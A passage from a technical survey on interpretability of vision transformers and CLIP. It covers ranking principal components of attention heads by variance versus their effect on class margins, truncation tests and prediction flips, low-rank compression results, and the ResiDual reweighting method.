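Salfati kept 99.9% of the variance, yet the perplexity still tripled. Delisle and Tan found 97% of the variance on one component in the same model's middle layer. Most of the variance that Salfati kept therefore probably came from a few extreme tokens, while the other tokens lost much of what distinguished them.

Salfati describes a direction's importance as its variance times the model's sensitivity to it. The margin formula has the same form, with (vⱼ·d)² as the sensitivity. Salfati found that sensitivity was about the same in all 768 directions and concluded that importance must be spread widely. But if sensitivity is uniform, importance is exactly as concentrated as variance, so the paper's explanation of its result is inconsistent. A better explanation is that variance averaged over all tokens is a poor measure when a few tokens supply most of it.

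### Position and background

Other large components reflect real properties of the image that have little to do with its content. In *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations*, Hjelkrem-Tan, Aasan and colleagues (2026) computed the principal components of patch tokens in eight vision transformers, six of which had learned by predicting hidden patches of an image from the visible ones.

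To find components that ignore content, the researchers recorded how often each patch position had a positive score, first on ImageNet photographs and then on 50,000 synthetic images made of noise and colour gradients. A component got a high score for "semantic invariance" if the two patterns were similar and clear-cut. In all six models that predict hidden patches, the two highest-scoring components separated left from right and top from bottom, and they were also among the leading components by variance. DINO and DeiT3, which are trained differently, showed no such pattern. Suppressing the invariant components improved the models' results on segmentation and classification without any training.

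This mainly concerns analyses of patch tokens. A matrix of patch tokens has rows from every part of the image, so position can be one of its largest sources of variation. But the rows of a head's contribution matrix all come from the class token, which has the same position in every image.

The images seem to determine whether the leading component follows the object or the background. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026), which trains models to plan routes through a simulated maze, reports that the first component of DINOv2 and two related encoders correlated with the background and with distracting objects. In the bird photographs that Murata and Hotta analysed, the leading components mostly covered the bird. A bird that fills much of the picture creates a lot of variation between patches, but the parts of a maze image that matter for planning may occupy only a few patches.

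Murata and Hotta also doubted that the largest components are the most useful, because closely related species may differ in some small part of the body, which a minor component would capture better. They added a module that learns to mix the eight leading components into four for each image. Compared with using all eight directly, this raised accuracy in 10 of 15 combinations of dataset and layer, lowered it in four and made no difference in one, with changes of at most about one percentage point. Choosing components by size therefore worked fairly well for this task. However, the module could only mix the eight largest, so the experiment does not show what smaller ones would have added.

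### Comparing components from different heads

Explained variance is a percentage of one head's total variance, so it cannot be used to compare components from different heads. In the four-image example, the first component has a variance of 9, which is 90% of its head's total. Suppose the first component of a second head explains 99% of a total variance of 0.1. This component has the higher percentage, but its variance is only 0.099.

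The first component explains a much larger share of the variance in early heads than in late ones, so ranking components by explained variance would mistakenly favour early heads, whose direct effects are small.

Singular values can be compared across heads if all the heads are measured on the same images and in the same output space. If the number of images K differs, each singular value must first be divided by √K. Comparisons between models need a further correction because CLIP's predictions depend only on the angles between image and text embeddings, so doubling every contribution in a model would double its singular values without changing any prediction. Dividing the singular values by the standard deviation of the model's full output removes this arbitrary scale.

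The variance of a component's contribution to the margin is a better basis for comparison, since it measures every head's effect on the same class scores. But the variances of different heads do not generally add up to the variance of the total margin, because heads can reinforce or oppose each other. In the example, the head gives images C and D margins of +2 and −2. Suppose a second head gives them −1.5 and +1.5, and neither head affects the margin on A or B. The two heads' variances are 2 and 1.125, but the variance of the total is 0.125.

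The covariances of each head's part with the total margin add up to the variance of the total margin. They are 0.5 for the first head and −0.375 for the second, which sum to 0.125. The negative covariance shows that the second head works against the overall decision, which its variance does not show. The same calculation works for single components.

### Keeping the largest contributions in CLIP-ResNet

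The most direct evidence for ranking components by size in CLIP comes from models with a convolutional image encoder. In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman split each head of the final attention layer into one contribution per neuron (a channel of the last convolutional layer). Across images, the contributions of each neuron-head pair lie almost entirely along a single direction, so ranking the pairs by the length of their contributions is similar to ranking components by singular value.

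They measured the lengths on 1,000 ImageNet images and sorted the pairs by the average of their largest values. They then kept the same top pairs for every image and replaced the others with their means. Keeping 20% of the pairs lowered ImageNet accuracy from 70.7% by only about 5 percentage points. When they ranked whole neurons the same way, keeping the top 10% gave accuracy almost 38 points lower than keeping the top 10% of pairs. A larger model showed the same pattern.

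This is good evidence that the decision depends mostly on pairs with large contributions. A comparison with a random 20% of pairs would make it stronger, since the result could partly reflect redundancy. Unlike a ranking by singular value, this ranking favours pairs that respond very strongly to a few images. It also counts the mean, so a pair that adds the same long vector to every image would rank near the top, even though keeping it would have the same effect as replacing it with its mean.

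### Choosing 5% of the heads

Basile and colleagues tested a different criterion, how well a head's contribution fits the model's output. For each image, they calculated the correlation between the entries of a head's vector and those of the full output vector, then averaged it over images. They kept the 5% of heads with the highest averages (19 of the 384 heads in a large CLIP model) and set everything else to zero, including the MLPs. They also selected heads by accuracy on labelled images and, separately, at random.

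The table shows accuracy averaged over ten image-classification datasets. DINOv2 and the transformer trained with labels have no text encoder, so each of their class vectors is the model's average output for that class's training images.

| Model | Chosen by correlation | Chosen with labels | Chosen at random | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, large | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| CLIP (OpenAI), large | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
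| BLIP, large | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| OpenCLIP, base | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| CLIP (OpenAI), base | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| DINOv2, large | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| ViT trained with labels, large | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

Heads chosen by correlation did far better than random ones in every model, and nearly as well as heads chosen with labels. On average, they beat the full model only in OpenCLIP's large model. The other models lost one to seven points, which is small for discarding 95% of the heads.

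In OpenCLIP's large model, the 19 selected heads also did better than all 384 heads together without the MLPs, which reached 0.62. This is probably partly because setting the MLPs to zero also removes their constant contribution. When Gandelsman and colleagues instead replaced the MLPs with their means on ImageNet, accuracy fell by only one to three points.

The handwritten digits of MNIST were an exception. In OpenCLIP's large model, heads chosen by correlation reached 0.74 and heads chosen with labels reached 0.85, while the full model reached 0.54. The digits differ from ordinary photographs, and much of the output's variation on them seems unrelated to which digit an image shows. When Basile and colleagues searched for the text description that best explained this variation, the first result was "Image with a whirlpool of brimstone". For the heads chosen with labels, the first three descriptions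 all concerned the number of subjects in an image.

A third way of choosing heads used the class names but no labels. Before calculating the correlation, Basile and colleagues restricted both vectors to the space spanned by the class texts. Like the factor (vⱼ·d)² in the margin formula, this ignores variation that cannot affect the decision. Accuracy rose from 0.74 to 0.84 on MNIST and from 0.48 to 0.57 on the house numbers of SVHN. On the other eight datasets it changed by at most two points. The output's overall variation was therefore a good enough guide to the variation that mattered for most of these tasks, but not for the digit datasets.

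The experiment ranks whole heads, so it doesn't show how well singular values rank the components within a head. Correlation also doesn't depend on size, so a head with tiny contributions parallel to the output would score higher than one with large contributions at a slight angle to it. And because the correlation is computed over the entries of a single image's vectors, a head can score well by adding the same vector for every image, if the outputs share that vector.

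### Evidence against ranking by size in language models

Some studies of language models conclude that the directions of largest variation are nearly unrelated to prediction. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports an angle of 73 to 82 degrees, depending on the set of prompts, between the direction that determines the next word and the main axes of variation in the final layer. In Mistral 7B, Salfati found an overlap of only 4% between the 128 leading components of a middle layer and the 128 directions that correlate best with the final layer's output.

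Both results are less surprising than they seem, because almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. At an angle of 82 degrees, about 2% of the prediction direction's squared length lies along the main axes, and at 73 degrees, about 9% does. In 1,000 dimensions, a random direction would have on average 1% of its squared length along any ten axes. Two random sets of 128 directions would overlap by about 3% in Mistral's 4,096 dimensions, if overlap means shared squared length. Salfati's method also corrects for the variance of each direction, so it should not favor directions with large variance.

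Even if the prediction direction were randomly oriented, ranking components by size would usually work. In the earlier calculation, the larger of two components had the greater effect 80% of the time. Size would mislead only if large components were systematically less aligned with the prediction direction than small ones.

Cancedda's *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024), which applies SVD to a language model's unembedding matrix, presents a stronger counterexample. A change along one of the matrix's weakest directions barely alters the scores for the next token. Yet Cancedda found that signals along these directions drive attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. The model could still predict text well without sizable parts of the spectrum, provided that the attention sinks were preserved.

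This finding shows that directions with almost no direct effect can be essential to the computation. It does not show that components with little variance in a head's output are important, because this spectrum belongs to a weight matrix. The largest components in the residual stream can also be essential while having almost no direct effect. Delisle and Tan put the dominant component back after training their networks without it, because the language model uses it for attention sinks. For vision transformers, the margin formula would rank such a component low in an early head, which would be correct for its direct effect but wrong for its overall importance.

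### Ranking by relevance

A researcher can search directly for the directions that have a large effect on the prediction, instead of ranking principal components by their effect. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) introduced a version of PCA that does this, Principal Relevant Component Analysis (PRCA), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*.

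PRCA needs two vectors for each image. One is the activation vector a, which could be a head's contribution. The other is the context vector c, which records how strongly the score for a chosen class responds to each number in a. The relevance of a unit direction u is then

(u·a)(u·c)

The relevance of a direction u is large if the activation a lies along u and the class score also responds to u. PRCA finds the direction with the highest average relevance, which is the leading eigenvector of the average of acᵀ + caᵀ, and the next eigenvectors give further directions. If c equalled a, the relevance would be (u·a)² and PRCA would be the same as PCA without centring.

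In the four-image example, suppose images A and C belong to the first class. Their mean is (2, 1), and the context vector for the margin is d = (1, −1) for both. PCA without centring gives the direction (1, 1)/√2, which has zero relevance because it is perpendicular to d. PRCA gives (0.99, −0.16), which has an average relevance of 2.08. The average margin is only 1 because the remaining direction has a relevance of −1.08.

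The example also shows that PRCA adds little when c is the same for every image. The leading direction then always lies halfway between the mean activation and c, and all but two directions have an eigenvalue of zero. This is the case for a head's direct effect on the margin between two fixed classes. PRCA is more useful in earlier layers, where the response differs from image to image.

Chormai and colleagues tested PRCA on convolutional networks. For each class, they collected 10,000 activation vectors from 500 training images and computed the context vectors with one of two attribution methods. The first, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), passes the class score back through the network one layer at a time. The second uses Shapley values, which measure the effect of removing a part, averaged over many combinations of the other parts.

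The activations were projected onto a single direction and used to make a heatmap, and image patches were then removed in order of their heatmap values. A good heatmap makes the class score fall quickly, which gives a low number in the table.

| Network and attribution method | Random direction | PCA | PRCA | No projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, LRP | 9.28 | 7.92 | 5.36 | 5.97 |
| VGG16, Shapley values | 8.82 | 6.07 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
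| NFNet-F0, LRP | 5.46 | 6.64 | 3.84 | 3.75 |
| ResNet18, LRP | 4.81 | 3.89 | 3.80 | 3.60 |

In NFNet-F0, the direction of greatest variation was a worse choice than a random one. In VGG16 with LRP, one PRCA direction gave a better heatmap than the full activations, probably because the projection removed evidence against the class. But PRCA's advantage over PCA depends on the setting. With Shapley values on VGG16 it was 0.32, about the size of the error bars, and on ResNet18 it was well within them. The PCA was also uncentred, so its first direction may mostly have been the mean, and centring might have improved or worsened its results.

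A related method from the same paper divides the activations into several subspaces that are relevant to different parts of the image. In one picture of a basketball game, it separated the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. Using context vectors improved the separation in VGG16, from 3.20 to 2.81 on a similar test, but made no difference in NFNet-F0, where both versions scored 1.96.

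Directions chosen by their relevance to the prediction change with the class, so a head would have up to 1,000 different sets of them on ImageNet, and none would describe what the head does in general. They also change with the attribution method, and researchers do not agree on which method is right. One such method, LRP, requires access to every layer of the network, while SVD needs only the head's outputs.

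Keeping the principal components and reranking them by how much variance each contributes to the margin takes less computation. Each component keeps the same direction and label for every task, and only its rank changes. ViT-L-14 has about 24,600 components in its 384 heads, so reranking them for 1,000 classes takes only about 25 million inner products. However, reranking cannot correct poorly chosen directions. If the direction that matters for a decision lies between several components, its contribution will be split among them and none will match it.

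## When does a low-rank approximation keep the model's predictions, and when does it lose them?

The margin formula estimates how much each component matters to a decision. Researchers can check the estimate by truncating every head to its first r components and seeing which predictions change. A prediction stays the same if the combined effect of the dropped components lowers each margin by less than its original value. Explained variance can't show whether this holds for a single image, because it is an average over many images.

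### The truncation test

In the earlier notation, the rank-r approximation of a head's contribution to image k keeps the mean and the first r terms:

c̃ₖ = m + tₖ₁v₁ + … + tₖᵣvᵣ

A test of this approximation needs two sets of images:

1. Fit the mean and the components of every head on the first set.
2. Run the second set through the intact network and record all the terms of the output sum.
3. Replace each head contribution with its rank-r approximation, using the mean and components from step 1.
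4. Add up the terms again and classify the images with the new representation.
5. Repeat for several values of r. For each, report the accuracy, the share of images that keep their original prediction, and the change in the margins.

The second set is necessary because the components fit the first set better than any other set of as many directions could, and they may fit new images less well.

With r = 0, every head contributes only its mean, which is mean-ablation. At the head's full rank, about 64 in ViT-L-14, the approximation changes nothing. Since both ends of the resulting curve are known in advance, the useful information is how quickly it rises between them compared with the curve for randomly chosen directions. A random r-dimensional subspace of a 64-dimensional space keeps r/64 of the variance on average, so 10 random directions keep about 16% and 60 keep about 94%.

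An experimenter also has to decide what to do with the MLPs and the heads that aren't being studied. Leaving them intact isolates the effect of truncation. Replacing their outputs with their means lowers accuracy somewhat by itself, so the fair baseline is then a model with the same replacements and the studied heads at full rank.

### Accuracy can hide changed predictions

Suppose that truncation changes 600 of 10,000 predictions, 300 from correct to wrong and 300 from wrong to correct. Accuracy stays the same, although 6% of the predictions have changed. Accuracy also doesn't change when an image moves from one wrong class to another.

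Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared compressed language models with the originals and found that similar proportions of answers flipped from correct to incorrect and from incorrect to correct. Models with nearly the same accuracy could therefore behave quite differently for users. The researchers recommend reporting the share of answers that flip, along with the KL divergence, which measures how far the compressed model's probabilities are from the original ones.

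*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that the number of flips at a given divergence depends on the collection of texts. One reason is that the same change in probabilities flips more answers when more of them were only slightly more probable than the runner-up.

*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), another study of compression, counts a flip whenever the compressed and uncompressed models' top choices differ, whether or not either is correct. It also reruns the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and input orders to count the flips caused by numerical noise alone. The flip count from a truncation test should be interpreted only if it exceeds this baseline.

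Accuracy alone leaves the share of flipped predictions very uncertain. If accuracy falls from 75.25% to 72.77%, at least 2.48% of the predictions must have changed. As many as 51.98% could have changed, because the two models must agree only on the images that both classify correctly, and these could be as few as 75.25 + 72.77 − 100 = 48.02% of the total.

### When a prediction survives

Let y be the class that the intact model predicts for an image with representation M. For any other class k, write dₖ for the text vector of y minus the text vector of k, both scaled to length one. The margin over class k is

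gₖ = M·dₖ

which is positive because y won. As before, the length of the image vector can be left out.

Truncation removes a vector eʰ from head h, made up of the components after the r-th. The total removed is e = Σₕ eʰ, and the new margin is

(M − e)·dₖ = gₖ − e·dₖ

The prediction therefore survives exactly when

e·dₖ < gₖ for every other class k

If the dropped part favoured class k over the originally predicted class y, then e·dₖ is negative and removing that part increases y's margin over k.

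The condition has to hold for every other class, not only the runner-up. Suppose an image has a margin of 0.5 over class B and 1.2 over class C, and the dropped part contributed 0.3 to the first margin and 1.4 to the second. The new margins are 0.2 and −0.2, so the prediction changes to C, although B was the runner-up.

A stricter condition uses only the length of the dropped part, e. Since e·dₖ is at most the length of e times the length of dₖ, the prediction stays the same whenever e is shorter than gₖ divided by the length of dₖ, for every k. This ratio is the distance from M to the boundary where classes y and k tie. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it covers the worst case, in which e points straight at the boundary.

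These conditions also explain why many flips don't show up in accuracy. In a task with two classes, where errors are small and do not depend on the margin, an image flips only if the error moves it across the boundary. The share of flips is therefore roughly the density of images at the boundary times the average size of the change in margin. The model is least sure about images near the boundary. If it is right about half the time there, flips correct about as many predictions as they spoil, and accuracy barely changes.

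### What the Eckart–Young theorem does not guarantee

The Eckart–Young theorem concerns the total squared error. A small total limits how many images can have a large error. If the average squared length of the error is B, at most a fraction B/b² of the images can have an error longer than b. But this bound does not identify those images, and a small total error can still change predictions in three ways.

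Most of the error from a low-rank approximation can fall on a few images. For example, a head might have two components, measured on 10,000 images. Every image scores either 0.5 or −0.5 on the first, which gives a variance of 0.25. Ten images score 9 on the second and the rest score zero, which gives a variance of about 0.08. A rank-1 approximation drops the second component because it has the lower variance. The approximation is exact for 9,990 images, but for the other ten it removes a vector 18 times as long as the first component's contribution.

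The error can also lie along the directions that separate the classes. In the earlier four-image example, the rank-1 approximation kept 90% of the variance but removed the whole margin between the two classes for images C and D.

Errors from different heads can also add up. Suppose truncating each of 64 heads changes a margin by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. The sum of these changes has a standard deviation of 0.8 if they are uncorrelated, because they partly cancel, and 6.4 if they are perfectly correlated. The Eckart–Young theorem applies to each head separately and does not limit the correlation between errors from different heads.

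Truncation can create a signal that the intact model did not have. In the earlier case of two heads that add and subtract the same vector for stripes, the vectors cancel in the intact output. If the stripes direction is among the leading components of the first head but not of the second, truncation keeps the addition and drops the subtraction. The output then has an error of the same length as the second head's error, even though neither head mattered for the decision before truncation.

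Research on compressing language models supports the distinction between reconstruction error and task performance. In *Language model compression with weighted low rank factorization*, Hsu, Hua and colleagues weighted each parameter by its importance to the prediction before applying SVD to the weight matrices. This preserved more of the models' accuracy than plain SVD, although it did not necessarily reconstruct the matrices more accurately. The equivalent for a head's contributions would be to keep the components that contribute most to the margins instead of those with the largest singular values.

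### Late heads with up to 60 directions

The most relevant truncation experiment on CLIP uses text directions instead of principal components. Gandelsman and colleagues projected the contribution of each of the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L-14 onto the directions that TextSpan had chosen for that head. They replaced the MLPs and the earlier attention layers with their means. With 60 directions per head, ImageNet accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the intact model.

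Only part of this 2.48-point loss can come from the truncation. Replacing the MLPs alone causes a loss of 1.13 points. If the losses are additive, the earlier attention layers and the missing directions together account for the other 1.35 points.

The result is also weak evidence about whether the heads are low-rank, because 60 directions is close to a head's full rank. Smaller sets are more informative. Gandelsman and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 directions, and also tried choosing the directions from common English words or random vectors. The descriptions written by ChatGPT gave higher accuracy than either alternative at every size.

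The random vectors are a fairly demanding baseline, because TextSpan still picked the best ones from the pool. Beating them means sentences about images lie closer to the directions these heads use than arbitrary vectors do. Principal components would explain at least as much variance on the images used to fit them, so a curve for PCA would probably lie higher. But accuracy doesn't depend only on variance, so someone would have to test this.

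### One component for each neuron

Gandelsman and colleagues (2024) define a neuron's second-order effect as what it adds to the output through later attention heads. They approximated the effect of every neuron in a layer of OpenAI's ViT-B-32 by its mean plus a single component, both fitted on about 5,000 ImageNet training images. Accuracy on the validation images fell negligibly, whichever layer they chose.

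In layer 9, this one component explained only 48.2% of the variance in the neurons' effects, so more than half of the variance was almost irrelevant to the predictions. The earlier ablation of the same layer showed that the effects themselves did matter.

Each neuron has a significant effect on fewer than 2% of the images, which explains much of the result. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this by replacing each neuron's effect with its mean. Accuracy hardly changed when they did this on all the other images, but it fell considerably when they did it on the 100 images with the largest effects. They had also fitted each component only to images with large effects, so the approximation was best on the images where the effect mattered. Ordinary PCA over all images would not ensure this. Errors from thousands of neurons may also have partly cancelled out.

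A neuron's second-order effect is simpler than a head's contribution, because each later head multiplies the neuron's signal by a fixed vector and only the strength varies with the image. Two attention layers with 12 heads each follow layer 9, so the effect of a neuron in that layer can vary along at most 24 directions. Keeping one component out of 24 is a real reduction, but the result does not imply that one component would be enough for a head.

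The first component explained only 11.0% of the variance in indirect effects. A neuron's effect spreads over many more directions once the MLPs in later layers can also respond.

### Neurons and neuron-head pairs in CLIP-ResNet

In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman tested a few values of r on the convolutional version of CLIP. They fitted components on 1,000 images from the ImageNet test set and measured accuracy on the validation set.

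| Part approximated | Components kept for each | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | – | 70.7 |
| Neuron-head pairs | 1 | 70.7 |
| Whole neurons | 1 | 66.9 |
| Whole neurons | 2 | 69.0 |
| Whole neurons | 3 | 69.7 |
| Whole neurons | 4 | 70.0 |

Neuron-head pairs get a perfect score because each pair's contribution has rank one by construction, so one component loses nothing. At each position in the image, the neuron outputs one number, which the head multiplies by an attention weight and by a row of its value-output matrix. That row is the same for every image, so summing over positions always gives a single number times the same vector.

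The results for whole neurons are more informative, because a neuron's contribution is a sum over several dozen heads, each with its own fixed vector, and could vary along as many directions. Keeping one component per neuron comes within 3.8 points of the intact model, and keeping four comes within 0.7. Each additional component recovers less than the one before, as expected if the first few carry most of the information relevant to the classes.

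None of these experiments varies r over its full range for the principal components of a vision transformer's heads, and no other published experiment seems to. Basile and colleagues truncated to 90% of the variance, but they also trained new weights, so their results don't isolate the effect of truncation. Nobody can yet say how many components per head are enough to preserve, for example, 99% of CLIP's predictions.

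### Feeding the approximation into later layers

The test described so far changes only the final sum, so the error in the output is exactly the sum of the dropped parts. If researchers make the replacement in the running network instead, the margin over class k falls by

(e + q)·dₖ

where e is the vector dropped directly and q is the resulting reduction in what the later layers add. If q points the same way as e, the later layers amplify the error. If it points the opposite way, self-repair reduces the error.

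If a running network keeps its predictions with 10 components per head, the dropped components may have been unimportant, or later layers may have compensated for their loss, which is called self-repair. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute some self-repair to redundancy, since many neurons in CLIP encode the same concept. Testing the approximation on the same images, both in the running network and in the final sum alone, helps to separate the two explanations. If predictions change when the replacement affects only the final sum but survive in the running network, the later layers must be compensating.

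Explaining what the late heads add to the representation requires the first test. A researcher who wants to claim that the network could work with simplified heads needs the second, and has to approximate the patch tokens as well. Components fitted to the class token may suit patch tokens poorly. In the letters head, for example, the leading component for patches concerned patterns.

The closest thing to a full sweep in a running network comes from language models. Wang and colleagues projected the attention output in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B onto its first n components and let the model continue from there. They then measured how much of the damage from deleting the output they had undone:

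share recovered = (loss with the output set to zero − loss with n components) / (loss with the output set to zero − original loss)

The attention output is easier to compress than the MLP output or the residual stream. About 1,600 of its 4,096 components (39.1%) recovered more than 99% of the loss, while the MLP output needed 95.3% of its components and the residual stream needed 96.9%.

These percentages apply to a whole layer with many heads, and the researchers changed only one layer. The measure is also relative, so recovering 99% of the loss increase can correspond to very different numbers of changed predictions. If setting a layer's output to zero raised the loss by 0.1, an increase of 0.001 would remain, compared with 0.08 if deleting the residual stream raised the loss by 8.

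### Low-rank compression of vision transformers

Approximating every layer at once is useful for making models smaller. Yu and Wu (2023), in *Compressing Transformers*, found that the weight matrices of vision transformers are close to full rank, but their outputs are not. A full-rank matrix can have nearly low-rank outputs if its inputs vary mostly along a limited number of directions.

Their method is the same rank-r approximation, applied to the output of a linear layer for all tokens. For a layer that computes y = Wx + b, they find the mean ȳ and the first k principal components of y, which form the columns of a matrix Uₖ. They then use

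y ≈ ȳ + Uₖ Uₖᵀ (Wx + b − ȳ)

The product UₖᵀW is a small matrix that can be computed once, so one large layer becomes two thin ones, the first with k outputs and the second with k inputs. If k is small enough, the two layers together have fewer parameters than the original.

Yu and Wu applied this to four linear layers in each block: the query-key-value projection, the attention output projection and the two MLP layers. They fitted the components on 2,000 unlabelled training images. The baseline was plain SVD of the weights, with half of the singular values kept in every layer. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent.

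| Model | Intact | Weights, 33% fewer parameters | Outputs, 20% fewer | Outputs, 33% fewer | Outputs, 33% fewer, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B | 81.85 | 77.21 | 81.76 | 81.21 | 81.62 |
| Swin-B | 83.47 | 74.30 | 82.89 | 81.15 | 82.68 |
| Swin-L | 86.25 | 82.02 | 85.94 | 85.04 | 85.44 |

DeiT-B lost only 0.64 points without retraining, although every approximated layer passed its errors on to the next. The fitting procedure did not account for these errors, because it collected all the outputs in one pass through the intact network. Yu and Wu note that small errors in single layers accumulate with depth, and they fine-tuned the whole network to correct them. Fine-tuning recovered about 1.5 of the 2.3 points that Swin-B had lost.

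The comparison with the weights is less clear-cut than the table suggests, because the two methods also differed in how they chose the ranks. For the outputs, Yu and Wu approximated one layer at a time, measured the KL divergence between the original and the new predictions, and kept more components in the layers where it was large. A second experiment on Swin-B, again with a third of the parameters removed and no fine-tuning, separates the two factors:

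| Matrix approximated | Half of the directions in every layer | Ranks chosen by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 74.30 | 80.24 |
| Outputs | 78.16 | 81.15 |

On Swin-B, choosing ranks by sensitivity improved the weight-based method by about six points. With these ranks, using outputs instead of weights added less than one point. These results suggest that keeping the same rank r in every head would be a poor way to approximate a vision transformer, and that using a fixed threshold of explained variance might be too. On a language model, however, the sensitivity-based ranks made the weight-based method much worse, so choosing ranks this way is not a general substitute for analysing outputs.

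The ranks in these models are still high. According to a formula in *LRCC* (2026), splitting a layer with n inputs and p outputs saves computation only if the rank is below np/(n + p). The same limit applies to saving parameters. In DeiT-B, the limit is 384 for the output projection of an attention layer, which has 768 inputs and 768 outputs. Removing a third of the parameters can therefore leave hundreds of components per layer. So although the results show that many directions can be removed, they don't show that a few are enough to keep the model's predictions.

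Yu and Wu also tested how many images the fitting needs. On Swin-B, accuracy before fine-tuning was 81.21% with 1,000 images and 81.22% with the whole training set of 1.28 million. But each image supplies many tokens, so even 1,000 images give a large number of rows. A head's contribution matrix has only one row per image, so its components would need more images to reach the same precision.

Later compression methods mostly still fit outputs. *Theoretical Guarantees for Low-Rank Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites numerical evidence that layer outputs are often closer to low-rank than the weights, and says that plain SVD of the weights usually needs fine-tuning afterwards. *Memory-Efficient Vision Transformers* (Azizi, Nazemi and Pedram, 2024) uses each layer's inputs to choose the approximation and lets the rank vary by layer. *Activation-Informed Pareto-Guided Low-Rank Compression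 for Efficient LLM/VLM* (2025) builds on Yu and Wu's finding to compress language and vision-language models.

*LRCC* states the objective most directly, as finding the matrix W̃ of rank at most r that minimises the total squared difference between XW and XW̃, where X is a matrix of inputs and W is a weight matrix. The best solution projects the outputs onto their first r singular directions, as the Eckart–Young theorem would suggest. This solution is optimal for one layer's outputs on the images or texts used for fitting. It has the same limitation as truncating a head, because the objective includes neither the margins nor the errors from other layers.

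### Rare classes and fine distinctions

SVD gives little weight to features that appear in few images. If a head adds a vector of length L for one class that makes up a share p of the dataset, this creates a variance of p(1 − p)L². For one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, that is about 0.001L². A vector of the same length added for half of all images, such as those taken outdoors, would create a variance of 0.25L², or about 250 times as much.

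The disadvantage is greater for a distinction between two similar classes. If a head's outputs for leopards and tigers differ only by a vector of length L, that difference accounts for a variance of only about 0.0005L² over all of ImageNet. A truncated head could therefore still separate animals from vehicles while losing the difference between a leopard and a tiger. Whether the prediction would change depends on how many other heads make the same distinction.

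There is little direct evidence that low-rank approximations lose distinctions between closely related classes. Yu and Wu fine-tuned their compressed DeiT-B on several datasets with such classes. With 40% fewer parameters, accuracy fell from 85.88% to 84.85% on bird species and from 97.77% to 97.02% on flowers, but rose from 79.87% to 80.80% on aircraft models. These changes are small and inconsistent in direction, but 100 epochs of training on each dataset could have restored distinctions that the compression had removed.

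Other ways of shrinking a model harm some classes more than others. *Compress and Compare* (2024) examines a face classifier after pruning, which set 99% of its weights to zero. Errors rose by 64.9% on the common label "not male" and by 145.5% on the rarer label "male". For age, they rose by 72.3% on "young" and by 96.5% on the rarer "not young". These numbers do not apply to truncated heads, because removing 99% of the weights is extreme and pruning does not select directions by variance.

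Small models can have low accuracy on similar classes even without compression. *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) compares image classifiers with 22,000 to 4.7 million parameters. The smallest were right almost 80% of the time on the easiest classes but almost never on the hardest, which included pairs such as boy and girl, maple and oak, and leopard and tiger. Inequality in accuracy between classes (zero means all are equal) fell from 0.26 in the smallest models to 0.09 in the largest. These models were limited in capacity during training, whereas truncation removes information a model has already learned.

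*TAP-Path* (2026), which prunes a model for classifying tissue samples, shows that overall accuracy can be high while accuracy on rare classes is much lower. One version reached 90.25% accuracy on validation images but averaged only 69.68% on the rare classes. In the test results, one type of rectal cancer had an F1 score of only 0.174, where F1 combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 at best. The unpruned model may do just as badly on some of these classes, so pruning did not necessarily cause the low scores.

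For CLIP's heads, the simplest check would be to report the share of predictions that change in each class at every rank r. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so one changed prediction moves a class's share by two percentage points. Grouping related classes, such as all the dog breeds, and counting changes within each group would give steadier numbers. It would also distinguish changes to a related class, such as leopard to tiger, from changes to an unrelated one, such as leopard to sofa.

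## What happens when components are reweighted or removed?

Truncation multiplies the dropped components by zero and the others by one. An experimenter can also choose other weights, and so amplify, weaken or reverse a single component. With a weight λⱼ on component j, the head's contribution to image k becomes

c̃ₖ = m + λ₁tₖ₁v₁ + λ₂tₖ₂v₂ + …

Reweighting component j by λⱼ changes the margin between two classes by (λⱼ − 1) tₖⱼ (vⱼ·d), where d is the difference between the classes' text vectors.

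Reweighting or removing a component can test its label. If a component tracks the season, removing it should make the model worse at telling winter from summer but should hardly affect how well the model tells dog breeds apart. The second prediction is as important as the first, because an edit that damages the whole representation would also make the model worse at telling seasons apart.

The test also needs a control, such as removing equally large components with unrelated labels. The colour-word experiment in *Head Pursuit* had all these parts, including a comparison with random heads.

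The evidence for CLIP's image encoder is less direct. Basile and colleagues reweighted principal components, but learned the weights by training on labelled images. Gandelsman and colleagues used text descriptions to choose what to remove, but removed whole heads. Gentile and colleagues removed single directions, but found them in the model's weights instead of the attention head outputs.

### How ResiDual works

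ResiDual is the reweighting method of Basile and colleagues. It treats each head and each MLP as a separate unit:

1. Run the 80,000 ImageNet images through the network and compute each unit's mean and principal components. These stay fixed from then on.
2. For a new task, encode the class names as text vectors, which also stay fixed.
3. For each image, subtract the unit's mean from its contribution and compute the score on every component.
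4. Multiply each score by that component's weight.
5. Multiply each component's direction by its new score and add up the results, which rotates the contribution back into the output space.
6. Add up all the units and compare the sum with the text vectors.

Training changes only the weights in step 4. It uses labelled images from the new task, makes at most 30 passes through them, and ends early once accuracy on validation images stops improving.

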